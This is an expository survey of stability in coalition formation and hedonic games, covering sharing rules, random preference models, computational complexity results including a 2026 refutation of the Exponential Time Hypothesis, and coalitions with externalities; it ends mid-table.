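Stability can also break down after groups have formed, because agents' values change or new agents arrive. *Stability Under Valuation Updates in Coalition Formation* (2026) studies changes in values and counts how many agents must switch coalitions to restore stability. In *Stability in Online Coalition Formation*, Bullinger and Romen (2025) study new arrivals. There, a rule must permanently assign each agent to a coalition on arrival, using only how the agents present so far value one another.

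Suppose that all agents put friends first, and that a and b, who are enemies, arrive before c. The rule must put a and b together or keep them apart:

- If it puts them together, c may turn out to be an enemy of both. Agent a then wants to leave, and b is glad to let it go.
- If it keeps them apart, c may turn out to be a friend of both. The rule can place c with only one of them, and the other will want to join. If it leaves c alone, both will want to join c.

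In either case, the result may not be contractually Nash-stable, although a stable partition exists in both games. If k such trios arrive one after another and each c is drawn at random, no rule, even a randomized one, reaches a stable partition in all of them with probability above 1/2^k.

No rule that places agents as they arrive can reliably produce an individually stable partition, even if all values are symmetric and take only two sizes, one positive and one negative. In Bullinger and Romen's proof, k² mutual enemies arrive first. Agent b arrives next and is a friend of k of them, chosen at random. The last agent, c, is a friend of b and of only one of b's friends. The partition can be stable only if b is with that friend, but the rule has to place b before c arrives. With 102 agents (k = 10), no rule has more than a one-in-ten chance of success. Bullinger and Romen also show that no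 rule can guarantee any positive probability of a core-stable partition.

A simple rule guarantees contractual individual stability if no agent values another at exactly 0. Each newcomer joins the oldest coalition whose first member values it positively, or starts a new coalition if there is none. The first agent to arrive gets everyone it likes and nobody it dislikes, so any change to its coalition would make it worse off. With that coalition fixed, the same is true of the first member of the next one, and so on. The partition is therefore Pareto-optimal after every arrival. If agents can value one another at 0, no rule can guarantee even contractual individual stability.

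Newcomers have no say under this rule. In the pursuit game, if the agent that wants company arrives first, the other must join it and stay permanently. If the agent that wants to be alone arrives first, both stay alone.

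## How do differences in ability and the sharing rule decide whether a stable partition exists?

A hedonic game can also describe coalitions that earn money, provided they divide it by a fixed rule. For example, a law firm might split its profits equally, or a platform for AI agents might set each member's percentage before any work begins. Agents who know what every coalition would earn can then work out their own share in each one and rank the coalitions by it. In Marek Pycia's *Stability and Preference Alignment in Matching and Coalition Formation*, agents form coalitions first and divide the output later, and they cannot offer one another side payments for joining.

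### The same earnings under two rules

If A, B and C can bargain freely, no division of their earnings is stable, but if they must share equally, the partition with A and B together and C alone is stable.

Now suppose that the coalitions earn the same totals but divide them as follows:

| Coalition | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB | 3.5 | 4.5 | – |
| AC | 4 | – | 3 |
| BC | – | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| ABC | 3⅓ | 3⅓ | 3⅓ |

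No partition of A, B and C is stable. If AB forms, AC blocks it, because A's payoff rises from 3.5 to 4 and C's from 0 to 3. BC then blocks AC, because C's payoff rises from 3 to 3.5 and B is no longer alone. AB then blocks BC, because B's payoff rises from 2.5 to 4.5 and A's from 0 to 3.5. AB also blocks the grand coalition, and any pair blocks the partition in which everyone is alone.

Under this rule, B gets more than A when they pair up, C gets more than B, and A gets more than C. This cycle is impossible if each agent has a fixed weight and every coalition divides its output in proportion to its members' weights. An agent's share is then its weight times the coalition's output per unit of weight, so all agents rank coalitions by output per unit of weight. This common ranking guarantees that a core-stable partition exists.

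But the partition may be a poor one. Suppose A has a weight of 3, B has 2 and C has 1. Output per unit of weight is 2 in BC, 1.75 in AC, 1.67 in the grand coalition and 1.6 in AB. B and C therefore pair up and earn 6 between them, while A earns nothing, although AB and AC would each produce more. If A's weight were 1, it would pair with C and earn 3.5. Pycia describes this as a form of hold-up, in which a strong bargainer can lose its partners because it cannot commit to taking less.

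### Equal sharing and sorting by ability

Equal sharing gives every agent the same weight, so agents always rank coalitions the same way, by output per member. The language-model agents studied by Guo and colleagues share equally, so they always have a core-stable partition, whatever their capability profiles.

Farrell and Scotchmer proved in *Partnerships* (1988) that the stable partition under equal sharing is unique, apart from exceptional cases such as ties. They also showed that when people differ in ability, equal sharing makes partnerships inefficiently small. Members gain from a newcomer only if it adds more than their current output per head, whereas total output rises if the newcomer adds more than it would produce elsewhere. C would add 2 to the 8 that A and B earn together, which is less than their average of 4, so they keep C out even though C produces nothing alone.

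Equal sharing also sorts agents by ability. Suppose a coalition's output depends only on its size and its members' abilities, and rises with each member's ability. Take two coalitions in a stable partition, and let S be the one whose output per head is at least as high. If the other coalition had a member more able than someone in S, S could replace that agent with the more able one. Output per head in S would rise, so the newcomer and the remaining members would all gain, and the new coalition would block the partition. So every member of S must be at least as able as every member of the other coalition.

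Under equal sharing, agents may group by ability even when mixed groups would produce more. Suppose two strong and two weak agents can work only in pairs. Two strong agents produce 10, a strong and a weak one produce 8, and two weak ones produce 2. The strong agents pair up and get 5 each, and the total for both pairs is 12. Two mixed pairs would produce 16, but each strong agent would get only 4. If agents could pay each other, a weak agent could offer a strong one 5.5 of the 8 they produce and keep 2.5, and both would be better off than in the sorted pairs.

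The argument holds only if a coalition's output rises with each member's ability. In the model of Guo and colleagues, output may not rise this way, so two strong agents with the same skills may have no reason to pair up.

### Pycia's theorem

Some sharing rules other than fixed weights also guarantee stability. Pycia identifies them by considering a set of games together, such as all the games that one sharing rule produces as the coalitions' outputs vary. Preferences are pairwise aligned if any two agents rank the coalitions that contain them both, except the grand coalition, in the same order and with the same ties.

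By the theorem, if enough coalitions can form and the set of games is rich, every game in the set has a core-stable partition if and only if preferences are pairwise aligned in every game in the set.

Enough coalitions can form if there are at least four agents and any of them may team up. The theorem also covers markets with two or more firms, each of which can hire at least two workers but not all of them. A set of games is rich if, for any game in it and any coalition C, the set also contains games with the following changes to how agents rank C, and no change to how they rank other coalitions:

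- If a member of C likes one other coalition at least as much as a second, C moves between the two in that member's ranking, possibly tied with one of them.
- C becomes worse than some other coalition for everyone who belongs to both.
- If one member strictly prefers C to some coalition and another member is indifferent between C and a third coalition, the second member comes to prefer the third coalition, while the first member's preference stays the same.

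Only the first of these is needed to show that alignment guarantees stability, while the proof of the converse uses all three. For a sharing rule, it is enough that each member's share rises continuously and without limit as the coalition's output rises.

Disagreement between two agents can leave a game without a stable partition. Suppose that a prefers S to T, b prefers T to S, and some agent d is in neither coalition. Richness allows a game in which a ranks the pair ad, and b ranks the pair bd, between S and T. If d prefers bd to ad, then a would leave T for ad, d would leave ad for bd, and b would leave bd for T. If d prefers ad to bd, then b would leave S for bd, d would leave bd for ad, and a would leave ad for S. In either case, richness also allows a game in which the members of the three coalitions in the cycle like every other coalition less, and that game has no stable partition.

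The theorem concerns sets of games, and a single game can be aligned without being stable, as in the second version of the running example. With three agents, any two share only one coalition besides the grand coalition, so they can't rank two such coalitions differently. Games in which agents can form only pairs are aligned for the same reason. For pair-only games, Pycia's *Supplement to “Stability and Preference Alignment in Matching and Coalition Formation”* (2012) replaces alignment with the absence of circles of three pairs like the one among A, B and C.

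### Which bargaining rules pass

Pycia shows that preferences are aligned under equal sharing, Nash bargaining, egalitarian and Rawlsian rules, and a contest among members for shares, but not under the Kalai–Smorodinsky bargaining solution.

Nash bargaining divides a coalition's output so as to maximise the product of the members' utilities. At the maximum, shifting a little output from one member to another cannot raise the product, so the ratio of utility to marginal utility is the same for every member. Economists call this ratio fear of ruin, because it measures how reluctant someone is to risk everything for a small gain. If utility is concave and starts at 0, an agent's ratio rises with its share. Each agent therefore gets more in a coalition with a higher common ratio, so all agents rank coalitions by that ratio.

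The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each member the same fraction of the utility it would get from the entire output. Suppose that a's utility equals its share and b's is the square root of its share. They produce 10 as a pair, and 16 if they admit a third member with the same utility as a:

| Rule | Pair: a, b | Trio: a, b | Who prefers the trio? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 6.67, 3.33 | 6.40, 3.20 | neither |
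| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 6.18, 3.82 | 6.63, 2.75 | only a |

Under Nash bargaining, a gets twice as much as b in every coalition they share, so any change that raises one's payoff also raises the other's. Under the other rule, the newcomer changes this ratio.

Pycia proves that every efficient sharing rule that guarantees a stable partition resembles Nash bargaining. Outside the grand coalition, such a rule divides output as if it were maximising a product of functions, one for each agent. A rule with fixed percentages guarantees a stable partition only if the ratio between any two agents' shares is the same in every coalition that includes both, again excluding the grand coalition.

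Pycia's example has two firms, F and G, and two workers, 1 and 2. F produces 27 with worker 1, 25 with worker 2 and 27 with both. G produces 43 with both workers but only 1 with one worker or none. The example's third sharing rule divides output in proportion to the utility each member would get from receiving all of it. Pycia calls this rule Kalai–Smorodinsky bargaining, although the standard solution sets members' utilities, rather than their shares of output, in those proportions.

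| Rule | F, 1 | F, 2 | G, 1, 2 | Stable partition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal sharing | 13.5, 13.5 | 12.5, 12.5 | 14.3 each | G with both workers, F alone |
| Nash | 20.2, 6.7 | 12.5, 12.5 | 18.4, 6.1, 18.4 | F with worker 1, the others alone |
| Proportional to utility | 13.1, 13.9 | 13.9, 11.1 | 18.6, 13.0, 11.4 | none |

Under the third rule, worker 1 leaves G for F, F then replaces worker 1 with worker 2, and worker 2 leaves F to join G and worker 1. Nash bargaining avoids this cycle, but its total is only 28, compared with 43 under equal sharing. Worker 1 gets slightly more from F than from G, and G cannot make up the difference.

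Equal sharing helps large coalitions more generally. Pycia considers coalitions whose outputs are drawn independently from distributions that depend only on coalition size and satisfy a common regularity condition. In this setting, equal sharing gives the grand coalition the best chance of being stable among efficient rules that guarantee stability.

### Sharing according to claims

Sometimes each agent has a claim, such as the funding a researcher needs, and no coalition earns enough to pay its members in full. *Rationing rules and stable coalition structures* (Gallo and Inarra, 2018) proves that a continuous sharing rule for such cases guarantees a core-stable partition if and only if it has two properties. First, no member's share may fall when the coalition earns more. Second, the rule must be consistent, meaning that if some members take their shares and leave, applying the rule again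 to what remains gives the others the same amounts as before.

The Shapley value is not consistent. In this setting, it pays agents in full in their order of arrival until the money runs out, and then averages over all orders. In an example by Gallo and Inarra, agents 1 to 4 claim 10, 50, 50 and 60, and only four coalitions earn anything:

| Coalition | Output | Shapley shares, in order |
|---|---|---|
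| {1,3} | 20 | 5, 15 |
| {2,3} | 34 | 17, 17 |
| {1,2,3} | 25 | 3.3, 10.8, 10.8 |
| {1,2,4} | 55 | 4.2, 24.2, 26.7 |

{1,3} blocks {1,2,4}, {2,3} blocks {1,3}, and {1,2,4} blocks {2,3}. {1,3} also blocks {1,2,3}, so no partition is stable. The sharing rule is inconsistent. In {1,2,4}, agents 1 and 2 together receive 28.3, but if they divided that sum by the same rule, agent 1 would get 5 instead of 4.2. A rule that gives every agent the same amount, up to its claim, is consistent, and under it the partition into {1,2,4} and {3} is stable.

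### Payment by voting power

Parties that form a government might divide cabinet seats according to how much each party's votes matter within it. Shenoy modelled this with the Shapley value of the voting game restricted to the coalition's members. In a minimal winning coalition, which would lose if any one member left, all members are equally necessary and get equal shares. The three-agent majority game, which has an empty core when agents bargain freely, has a stable partition under this rule. Any two agents can form a coalition and take ½ each, and neither could get more in another coalition.

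Four players can still go round in circles. In an apex game, one large party wins with any of three small ones, and the three small ones also win together. The shares are as follows:

| Winning coalition | Large party | Each small party |
|---|---|---|
| Large party and one small party | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Large party and two small parties | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| Three small parties | – | 1/3 |
| All four | 1/2 | 1/6 |

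If the large party governs with one small party, it would rather replace that party with the other two, because it would then need only one of them. Those two would rather govern with the third small party. But each small party would rather govern with just the large one. The three small parties would also rather govern together than join a coalition of all four. *Coalition Formation in General Apex Games Under Monotonic Power Indices* (Karos, 2013) reports a result by Shenoy that, among voting games with up to four players in which two separate coalitions can never both win, this is the only one with no stable coalition under this rule.

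The underlying problem is that a party's share can fall when others leave its coalition, even though fewer parties remain to share the same total. Shenoy called this the paradox of smaller coalitions. Here the large party's share drops from 2/3 to 1/2 when one of its two partners leaves. If the paradox never occurs, a stable coalition exists. *A note on the paradox of smaller coalitions* (Dimitrov and Haake, 2006) shows that a weaker condition is enough, namely that every winning coalition contains a minimal winning one in which no member gets a smaller share than in the larger coalition.

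The proof starts from a minimal winning coalition T with as few members as possible, each of whom gets 1/|T|. If a coalition X blocks T, then by the condition X contains a minimal winning coalition Y whose members get at least as much in Y as in X. Y and T must share a member, since two coalitions with no common member cannot both win. That member gets more in X than in T, and so more in Y than in T. But this is impossible, because Y also shares equally and has at least as many members as T.

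The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Dimitrov and Haake point out that the German parliament elected in 2005 violates it but still has a stable coalition. In *Government versus opposition. Who should be who in the 16th German Bundestag?* (2005), they compare several definitions of stability for that parliament and find that the most stable government consists of the Union parties and the Social Democrats. Those parties did govern together, but one match is weak evidence that parties value coalitions in this way.

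### Agents who want partners like themselves

Differences between agents can also matter when there is no output to share. *Metric Hedonic Games on the Line* (De la Haye, Soheil and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of marathon runners who want to train with others of similar pace. Each agent has a number, such as its pace. Its dissatisfaction with a group can be measured by the average distance between its number and the other members' numbers, the largest such distance, or the fraction of members beyond a threshold distance. A shortage of coaches limits the number of groups. Without that limit, agents who are content alone could all train alone.

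For all three costs, some partition is Nash-stable. If agents hate being alone, the grand coalition is an easy example. If they are content alone, the following procedure, which Igal Milchtaich and Eyal Winter devised for average distance, finds a stable partition into at most k groups:

1. Put each of the k − 1 slowest runners in a separate group and everyone else in the last group.
2. Whenever the slowest member of a group would prefer the next slower group, let it move there.
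3. Stop when no such runner wants to move.

The groups always stay sorted by pace. De la Haye and colleagues show that none of these moves gives the fastest member of a group a reason to move up, and that if any runner in a sorted partition wants to move, so does a runner at the edge of a group. With n runners, the procedure ends after at most kn moves.

Runners who switch groups in any order may never settle. If they judge groups by average distance or a threshold, twelve runners in two groups can return to their starting partition after eight moves, each of which benefits the mover. If they judge groups by the largest distance, the moves always end, but possibly at a bad partition. For example, two groups that each contain two slow and two fast runners are stable, because anyone who switches still has a runner of the other kind in the group. Separating the slow runners from the fast ones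 would reduce everyone's largest distance to zero.

In sorted groups, it is also impossible for two agents to both gain by trading places. But sorted groups do not always have the lowest total average distance. Suppose two agents have the number 1, five have 2 and two have 3, and they must form groups of four and five. The total is lowest, at 5.33, when the 1s and 3s are together and the 2s have their own group. The best sorted partition has a total of 5.67.

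These guarantees cover single moves and swaps. Based on a result by Milchtaich and Winter, de la Haye and colleagues expect that some cases have no stable partition if whole groups can move together. The guarantee for single moves can also fail when agents differ in more than one respect, such as pace and preferred distance, and each wants to be close to its group's average.

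## How common are stable partitions, and how hard are they to find?

The games in earlier sections that have no stable partition were designed that way. To find out whether such games are typical, several researchers have drawn agents' preferences at random and calculated how likely a stable partition is to exist.

### Random roommates

Suppose four agents must divide into two pairs, and each is equally likely to rank the other three in any order. No stable matching exists exactly when three of the agents have circular first choices and all three rank the fourth last, as in Gale and Shapley's example. Any of the four can be the one ranked last, the circle can run in two directions, and each of the other three has the required ranking with probability 1/6. The probability that no stable matching exists is therefore 8 × (1/6)³ = 1/27.

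Mertens (2015), in *Small random instances of the stable roommates problem*, calculated exact probabilities for up to 12 agents. For larger numbers, Mertens (2014), in *Stable Roommates Problem with Random Preferences*, used simulations:

| Agents | Probability that a stable matching exists |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.963 |
| 8 | 0.910 |
| 12 | 0.876 |
| 64 | 0.699 |
| 512 | 0.449 |
| 8,192 | 0.232 |
| 65,536 | 0.140 |
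| 458,752 | 0.085 |

The simulated probabilities fall roughly in proportion to n^(−1/4), so it takes 16 times as many agents to halve them. In 1994 Boris Pittel and Robert Irving proved that the probability is at most about 0.824 in the limit, which left open whether it goes to zero. Chin and Michelen (2026), in *The random stable roommates problem typically has no solution*, proved that it goes to zero and is at most n^(−1/17) for large n. This bound is probably far too high, since it falls much more slowly than the simulated probabilities and takes 131,072 times as many agents to halve.

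Chin and Michelen's proof starts from Pittel's result that the average number of stable matchings stays near 1.65, however many agents there are. They then show that a game that has a stable matching usually has many. In such a game, several small sets of agents can each swap partners among themselves without making the matching unstable. These sets usually don't overlap, and any combination of the swaps also gives a stable matching, so k possible swaps give 2^k matchings. The number of swaps grows like the logarithm of n, the number of agents, so the number of matchings grows like a power of n. The average can stay near 1.65 only if most games have no stable matching.

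### Random values

*Stability in Random Hedonic Games* (Bullinger and Kraiczy, 2024) studies additively separable games in which groups can have any size. Each agent's value for each other agent is drawn independently, with all numbers between −1 and 1 equally likely. In large games of this kind, whether a stable partition exists depends on who can veto a move.

If any member of a group can veto another's departure, the grand coalition is almost always stable, because one companion who wants an agent to stay is enough to keep it there. With ten agents, the probability that all ten have such a companion is (1 − 1/2⁹)¹⁰, or about 0.98. But about half the agents would rather be alone, and the veto keeps them in the group, as in the round table example.

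An individually stable partition must give every agent at least what it gets alone. Its groups must also be large enough that someone in each group objects to every outsider who wants to join. Bullinger and Kraiczy's algorithm builds one in three stages:

1. Divide the agents into 20 sets of nearly equal size. Within each set, form small groups whose members all value one another at ½ or more.
2. Merge these groups into larger ones, taking one from each set. Allow a merger only if no member dislikes its new companions enough to outweigh its original group.
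3. Add each remaining agent to a different merged group, choosing one that gives it a positive payoff.

The size of the merged groups is proportional to the logarithm of n. Each member of a group has a 50% chance of objecting to a given outsider, and the probability that nobody objects is at most n^(−19/8). There are at most n² outsider–group pairs, so the probability that some outsider could join some group is at most n^(−3/8), which goes to zero as n grows. The probability that every agent has a fellow group member who would veto its departure goes to one, so in almost every large game the partition is also contractually Nash-stable.

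The theorem is about extremely large games. The proof's lower bound on the payoff of an agent grouped in the first stage is positive only when the game has more than about a trillion agents, so the theorem gives no estimate for a game with ten or a hundred agents.

Without vetoes, stability almost disappears. Bullinger and Kraiczy prove that the probability of a Nash-stable partition goes to zero, by counting partitions and estimating how likely they are to be stable. A rough calculation for k coalitions of equal size makes this plausible. An agent stays put only if its own coalition is the best of the k and is at least as good as being alone. By symmetry, this has a probability of about (1 − 1/2^k)/k. There are at most k^n/k! such partitions, so the expected number in which all n agents stay put is at most about

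(1 − 1/2^k)^n / k!

If k is small, the numerator is very small in a large game, because some agent probably dislikes every coalition. If k is large, k! is very large. A full proof must also handle coalitions of unequal sizes.

### Why real preferences are not random draws

In these models, a's opinion of b is unrelated to b's opinion of a, or to what anyone else thinks of b. Real opinions are usually related, since people often agree about who is good at a job, and liking is often mutual. Either pattern can guarantee stability. If all agents rank possible roommates by the same ranking of ability, the best two pair up, then the next two, and so on. The resulting matching is stable for any number of agents. If values are symmetric, a Nash-stable partition always exists, whereas large games with independent draws almost never have one.

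Other patterns make stability less likely than in a random game. For example, an agent might value companions more able than itself and dislike less able ones, so the agents it wants to join want to avoid it.

Even a small change in the average value can reverse the result. Suppose the draws are uniform between −0.9 and 1.1. In a game with 1,000 agents, each agent expects about 100 from the grand coalition, with a standard deviation of about 18. Almost certainly, no agent wants to leave, so the grand coalition is Nash-stable. Bullinger and Kraiczy prove that this happens with near certainty in large games whenever the draws are uniform with a positive average. The random models therefore can't be used to estimate how often real groups are unstable unless there is evidence about their members' preferences.

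### Checking a partition and deciding whether a stable one exists

Checking whether a partition is core-stable means looking for a blocking coalition. There may be far too many coalitions to try them all, but it is easy to confirm that a given coalition blocks. NP is the class of problems in which every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. Most researchers believe that no such algorithm exists, but nobody has proved it.

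Deciding whether a stable partition exists can be harder. Thirty agents have about 8.5 × 10²³ partitions, and proving that one of them is stable requires ruling out every possible blocking coalition. Woeginger therefore asks whether there is a partition such that, for every coalition, that coalition does not block it. This is similar to asking whether a chess player has a move that wins against every reply.

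Problems of this form, with an easy check at the end, are in the class Σ₂ᵖ (read "sigma-two-p"). The hardest of them, called Σ₂ᵖ-complete, probably couldn't be solved quickly even by a machine that could solve every NP problem instantly. But if we can quickly check whether a partition is stable, then a stable partition is itself a short proof that one exists, so the existence question is in NP.

### A roommate cycle behind every element

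The difficulty also depends on how the input describes the preferences. A complete ranking for one of thirty agents would list more than 500 million coalitions. Woeginger points out that trying every partition takes only slightly more than polynomial time in the length of such an input, so the existence problem is unlikely to be NP-complete in this form.

In 2004 Coralio Ballester studied a shorter description of preferences, in which each agent lists only the coalitions it likes at least as much as being alone. Checking whether a partition is stable is then fast, because any coalition that could block it is on the lists, but deciding whether a stable partition exists is NP-complete.

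Woeginger's proof starts from a covering problem that is known to be NP-complete. The input is a set of elements and a list of permitted triples, and the question is whether some of those triples contain every element exactly once. For each element x, the proof creates three agents, x, x′ and x″:

- x likes every permitted triple containing it best, and equally. After those it ranks xx″ > xx′ > x.
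- x′ ranks xx′ > x′x″ > x′.
- x″ ranks x′x″ > xx″ > x″.

Without the triples, these three agents have the same cyclic preferences as the roommates. If x joins a permitted triple, it has its first choice and will not leave, so x′ and x″ can pair up even though x′ would prefer x. If x is in no permitted triple, the three agents have no stable arrangement.

A core-stable partition exists exactly when the covering problem has a solution. Take the elements 1 to 6 and the triples {1,2,3}, {3,4,5} and {4,5,6}. The first and last triples cover every element exactly once, so the game with 18 agents has a stable partition. If {2,4,6} replaces {4,5,6}, only {1,2,3} contains element 1, and once it forms, no permitted triple is left for 4, 5 and 6. At least one roommate cycle remains, so the game has no stable partition. A fast algorithm for deciding whether such games have a stable partition would therefore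 also solve the covering problem quickly.

Bullinger and Kraiczy note that many other hardness proofs for hedonic games use a small unstable game as a component. These proofs show hardness in the worst case. Deciding whether an additively separable game has an individually stable partition is NP-complete, but Bullinger and Kraiczy's algorithm quickly finds one in almost every sufficiently large random game of this kind.

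### Additively separable games

Describing an additively separable game with n agents takes only about n² numbers, but solving it can still be hard. Sung and Dimitrov proved that deciding whether a given partition has a blocking coalition is NP-complete, even if every agent's first priority is avoiding enemies.

The proof reduces the problem of deciding whether a friendship network contains k mutual friends to the problem of checking stability. Each agent in the network gets k − 2 new friends, who are also friends with one another but with nobody else. Each agent and its new friends form a coalition, which is a clique of k − 1. Agents who avoid enemies can gain only by joining a larger clique, so a blocking coalition exists exactly when the original network contains k mutual friends. Checking whether a given partition is core stable is therefore hard, even though a core-stable partition always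 exists in these games.

Sung and Dimitrov showed that deciding whether a stable partition exists in additively separable games is at least as hard as any problem in NP, and Aziz, Brandt and Seedig extended this result to games with symmetric values. Woeginger then proved that the general problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete.

When only single-agent moves are considered, checking whether a given partition is stable is fast, but deciding whether a Nash-stable or contractually Nash-stable partition exists is still NP-complete. Individual rationality is a weaker requirement: no agent may be worse off than it would be alone. Leaving every agent alone satisfies it. But if the agents must form exactly k coalitions, deciding whether an individually rational partition exists is NP-complete for every k of at least two, as Fioravantes, Gahlawat and colleagues (2026) prove in *Individual Rationality in Constrained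 Hedonic Games*.

When agents have friends and enemies, how hard it is to find a stable partition depends on whether they put being with friends or avoiding enemies first. *Individual Rationality in Constrained Hedonic Games* (Schierreich and Schlotter, 2026) shows that if friends come first, the problem is NP-complete even with two coalitions. If avoiding enemies comes first, the problem is the same as colouring a network so that no two enemies share a colour, which is fast with two colours but NP-complete with three.

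### Irving's algorithm for roommates

Roommate problems are an exception. Donald Knuth conjectured that deciding whether a stable matching exists was NP-hard, but in 1985 Irving found an algorithm that takes at most about n² steps, roughly the time needed to read everyone's rankings. It works as follows:

1. Each agent proposes to its favourite and moves down its list whenever someone rejects it. Every agent keeps the best proposal it has received and rejects the others.
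2. When everyone holds a proposal, many agents still hold one from somebody other than the agent they have proposed to. For each of them, find the next agent on its list who would accept it. Look for a circle in which each agent's next option is the agent that the following member currently proposes to.
3. Let everyone in the circle switch to its next option at the same time. Repeat until all proposals are mutual or somebody has no one left to ask.

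In the first case, the mutual proposals form a stable matching, and in the second, no stable matching exists. For Gale and Shapley's four boys, the first step is enough to show that none exists, because the three with circular preferences hold one another's proposals and all reject the fourth, who has no one left to propose to.

Solving random games takes even less work. Mertens found that each agent makes about √n proposals, so the algorithm reads only a small part of the rankings. A game with 458,752 agents took about 14 minutes.

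Jimmy Tan proved in 1991 that every roommate problem has a stable arrangement of agents into pairs and circles, where a lone agent counts as a circle of one. Each member of a larger circle prefers the agent before it to the agent after it. A circle with an even number of agents can split into stable pairs, but an odd one cannot, and the same odd circles appear in every stable arrangement. A stable arrangement with an odd circle is therefore a short proof that no stable matching exists. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems probably have no short proofs for either a yes or a no answer.

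### What changed in October 2026

NP-completeness doesn't give a precise running time, so many researchers assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis to get more precise lower bounds. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of assigning "true" or "false" to n variables to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most three of the variables. The hypothesis, as *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) states it, is that for some constant c > 0, no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(cn) steps, even allowing an extra factor that is a power of the input's length.

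The hypothesis is false. OpenAI announced a refutation in October 2026, which Lance Fortnow discussed that week on the blog *Computational Complexity* (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026), and Anthropic published another. The new algorithms are far too slow to make hard coalition problems easy. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that algorithms of Anthropic's type offer no advantage on general 3-SAT problems with fewer than about 2^6000 variables.

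Lower bounds that assumed the hypothesis are no longer supported, although some may still be true. The NP-completeness and Σ₂ᵖ-completeness results of Ballester, Sung and Dimitrov, and Woeginger still hold because they did not depend on it.

*Core Stability in Additively Separable Hedonic Games of Low Treewidth* (2024) contains a coalition result that did depend on the hypothesis. The paper gives an algorithm for deciding whether a core-stable partition exists. Its running time grows doubly exponentially, meaning that the exponent itself grows exponentially, with the treewidth of the network linking agents who care about each other. Treewidth measures how far a network is from being a tree. The paper's proof that no algorithm can avoid this growth assumed the hypothesis, but the algorithm itself is unaffected.

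A weaker, older assumption, the Satisfiability Hypothesis, may be enough to repair such proofs. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that this hypothesis is equivalent to ruling out 3-SAT algorithms that take 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps, for every constant ε > 0. The October results do not contradict it, and researchers can still use it to derive lower bounds in the usual way.

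The two 2026 papers on a fixed number of coalitions don't need this repair. Their hardness results rest on NP-hardness and W[1]-hardness. W[1]-hardness relies on a separate assumption, which the refutation does not settle.

### Finding the highest total value

A company that owns all the agents may care about their total output and not about whether any of them would gain by leaving their coalition. In that case, it needs a partition with the highest total value. In games with payments, only such a partition can have a non-empty core.

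Twenty agents have about 52 trillion partitions. Dynamic programming avoids listing them all by finding the most that each set of agents can earn, starting with the smallest sets. For a set S, it compares v(S) with the best total from every way of splitting S into two parts, using the answers already found for those parts. Each agent is in the first part, in the second part or outside S, so the method needs at most about 3^n comparisons for n agents, or 3.5 billion for twenty.

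Dynamic programming has no answer for the whole group until it finishes, whereas an anytime algorithm finds a usable partition early and improves it for as long as it runs. In 1999 Tuomas Sandholm and colleagues showed that, if no coalition has a negative value, an anytime algorithm for n agents must examine at least 2^(n−1) partitions before it can guarantee anything about the quality of its answer. Examining the grand coalition and every division into two coalitions is enough.

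Every possible coalition appears in at least one of these partitions. The best partition has at most n coalitions, so one of them is worth at least 1/n of the partition's total value, and the search finds a partition worth at least that much. A search through fewer partitions would miss some coalition, which could be worth any amount. For twenty agents, the search covers 524,288 partitions and guarantees only 5% of the highest total.

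Talal Rahwan and colleagues developed an exact anytime algorithm that groups partitions by the sizes of their coalitions. The partitions of twenty agents fall into only 627 such size patterns. For each pattern, the algorithm adds up the highest values of coalitions of the required sizes to get an upper limit on what any partition with that pattern can earn. With A, B and C, a pair and a single agent can earn at most 8 + 0 = 8. Once the algorithm has found the grand coalition, worth 10, it can discard all three partitions with that pattern without examining them. In the worst case it is slower than dynamic programming, so later algorithms combine the two.

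*Nash Welfare in Additively Separable Hedonic Games* (Pagano and Schlenga, 2026) reports that finding the highest total is NP-hard for additively separable games. Asymmetric values can destroy stability, but they don't affect this task. If a values b at 4 and b values a at 0, replacing both numbers with 2 leaves the total of every partition unchanged. Even approximating the highest total can be hard. If agents put avoiding enemies first, guaranteeing a total within a factor of n^(1−ε) of the highest is NP-hard for any constant ε > 0.

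## What changes when groups affect outsiders and agents look ahead?

The games so far have no externalities, meaning that a coalition's payoff does not depend on how outsiders group themselves. *N-person games in partition function form* (Thrall and Lucas, 1963) allows for externalities by replacing the value function with a partition function, which gives each coalition a payoff that depends on the whole partition. Whether leaving a coalition is beneficial then depends on what the other agents do next.

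### Three sellers

Suppose that three equal sellers can produce a good at no cost. If they offer a total quantity Q, the price is P = 1 − Q. Each coalition acts as one firm and chooses how much to sell, given what the others sell. If the others sell r in total, a coalition that sells q earns q(1 − r − q), which is highest when q = (1 − r)/2. With k coalitions, each therefore sells 1/(k + 1), the price is also 1/(k + 1), and each coalition earns 1/(k + 1)². A coalition's profit depends on how many coalitions there are, not on how many members it has. If members share equally, the payoffs are as follows:

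| Partition | Payoff to each seller | Total |
|---|---|---|
| All three together | 0.083 | 0.250 |
| A pair and a lone seller | 0.056 in the pair, 0.111 alone | 0.222 |
| All three alone | 0.0625 | 0.188 |

When two lone sellers form a pair, they sell less and the price rises, but the third seller responds by selling more. The third seller's profit rises from 0.0625 to 0.111, while the profit of each member of the pair falls from 0.0625 to 0.056. Mergers here have positive externalities, because they benefit outsiders.

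Each seller in the grand coalition of three gets 0.083. A seller that leaves gets 0.111 if the other two stay together, but only 0.0625 if they split up. The grand coalition is therefore stable only if each seller expects the other two to split up when it leaves.

### Four assumptions about the response

One traditional approach defines a coalition's value as the amount it can guarantee itself whatever the others do. Ray and Vohra (1999), in *A Theory of Endogenous Coalition Structures*, apply this approach to three sellers. The other two could flood the market and drive the price to zero, so a lone seller cannot guarantee itself any profit and should accept any share of the joint profit, however small. Ray and Vohra call this absurd because flooding the market would also ruin the other two sellers' profits.

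Hart and Kurz (1983), in *Endogenous Formation of Coalitions*, proposed four versions of stability, named after the Greek letters alpha, beta, gamma and delta. In all four, each partition gives every agent a fixed payoff, and the others can respond only by regrouping. A group that leaves may form one coalition or several. Abe (2019), in *Stable Coalition Structures*, restates the versions in terms of partitions alone:

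| Version | A group upsets a partition if all its members gain... | Are three sellers stable together? |
|---|---|---|
| α | under one plan, however the others regroup | yes |
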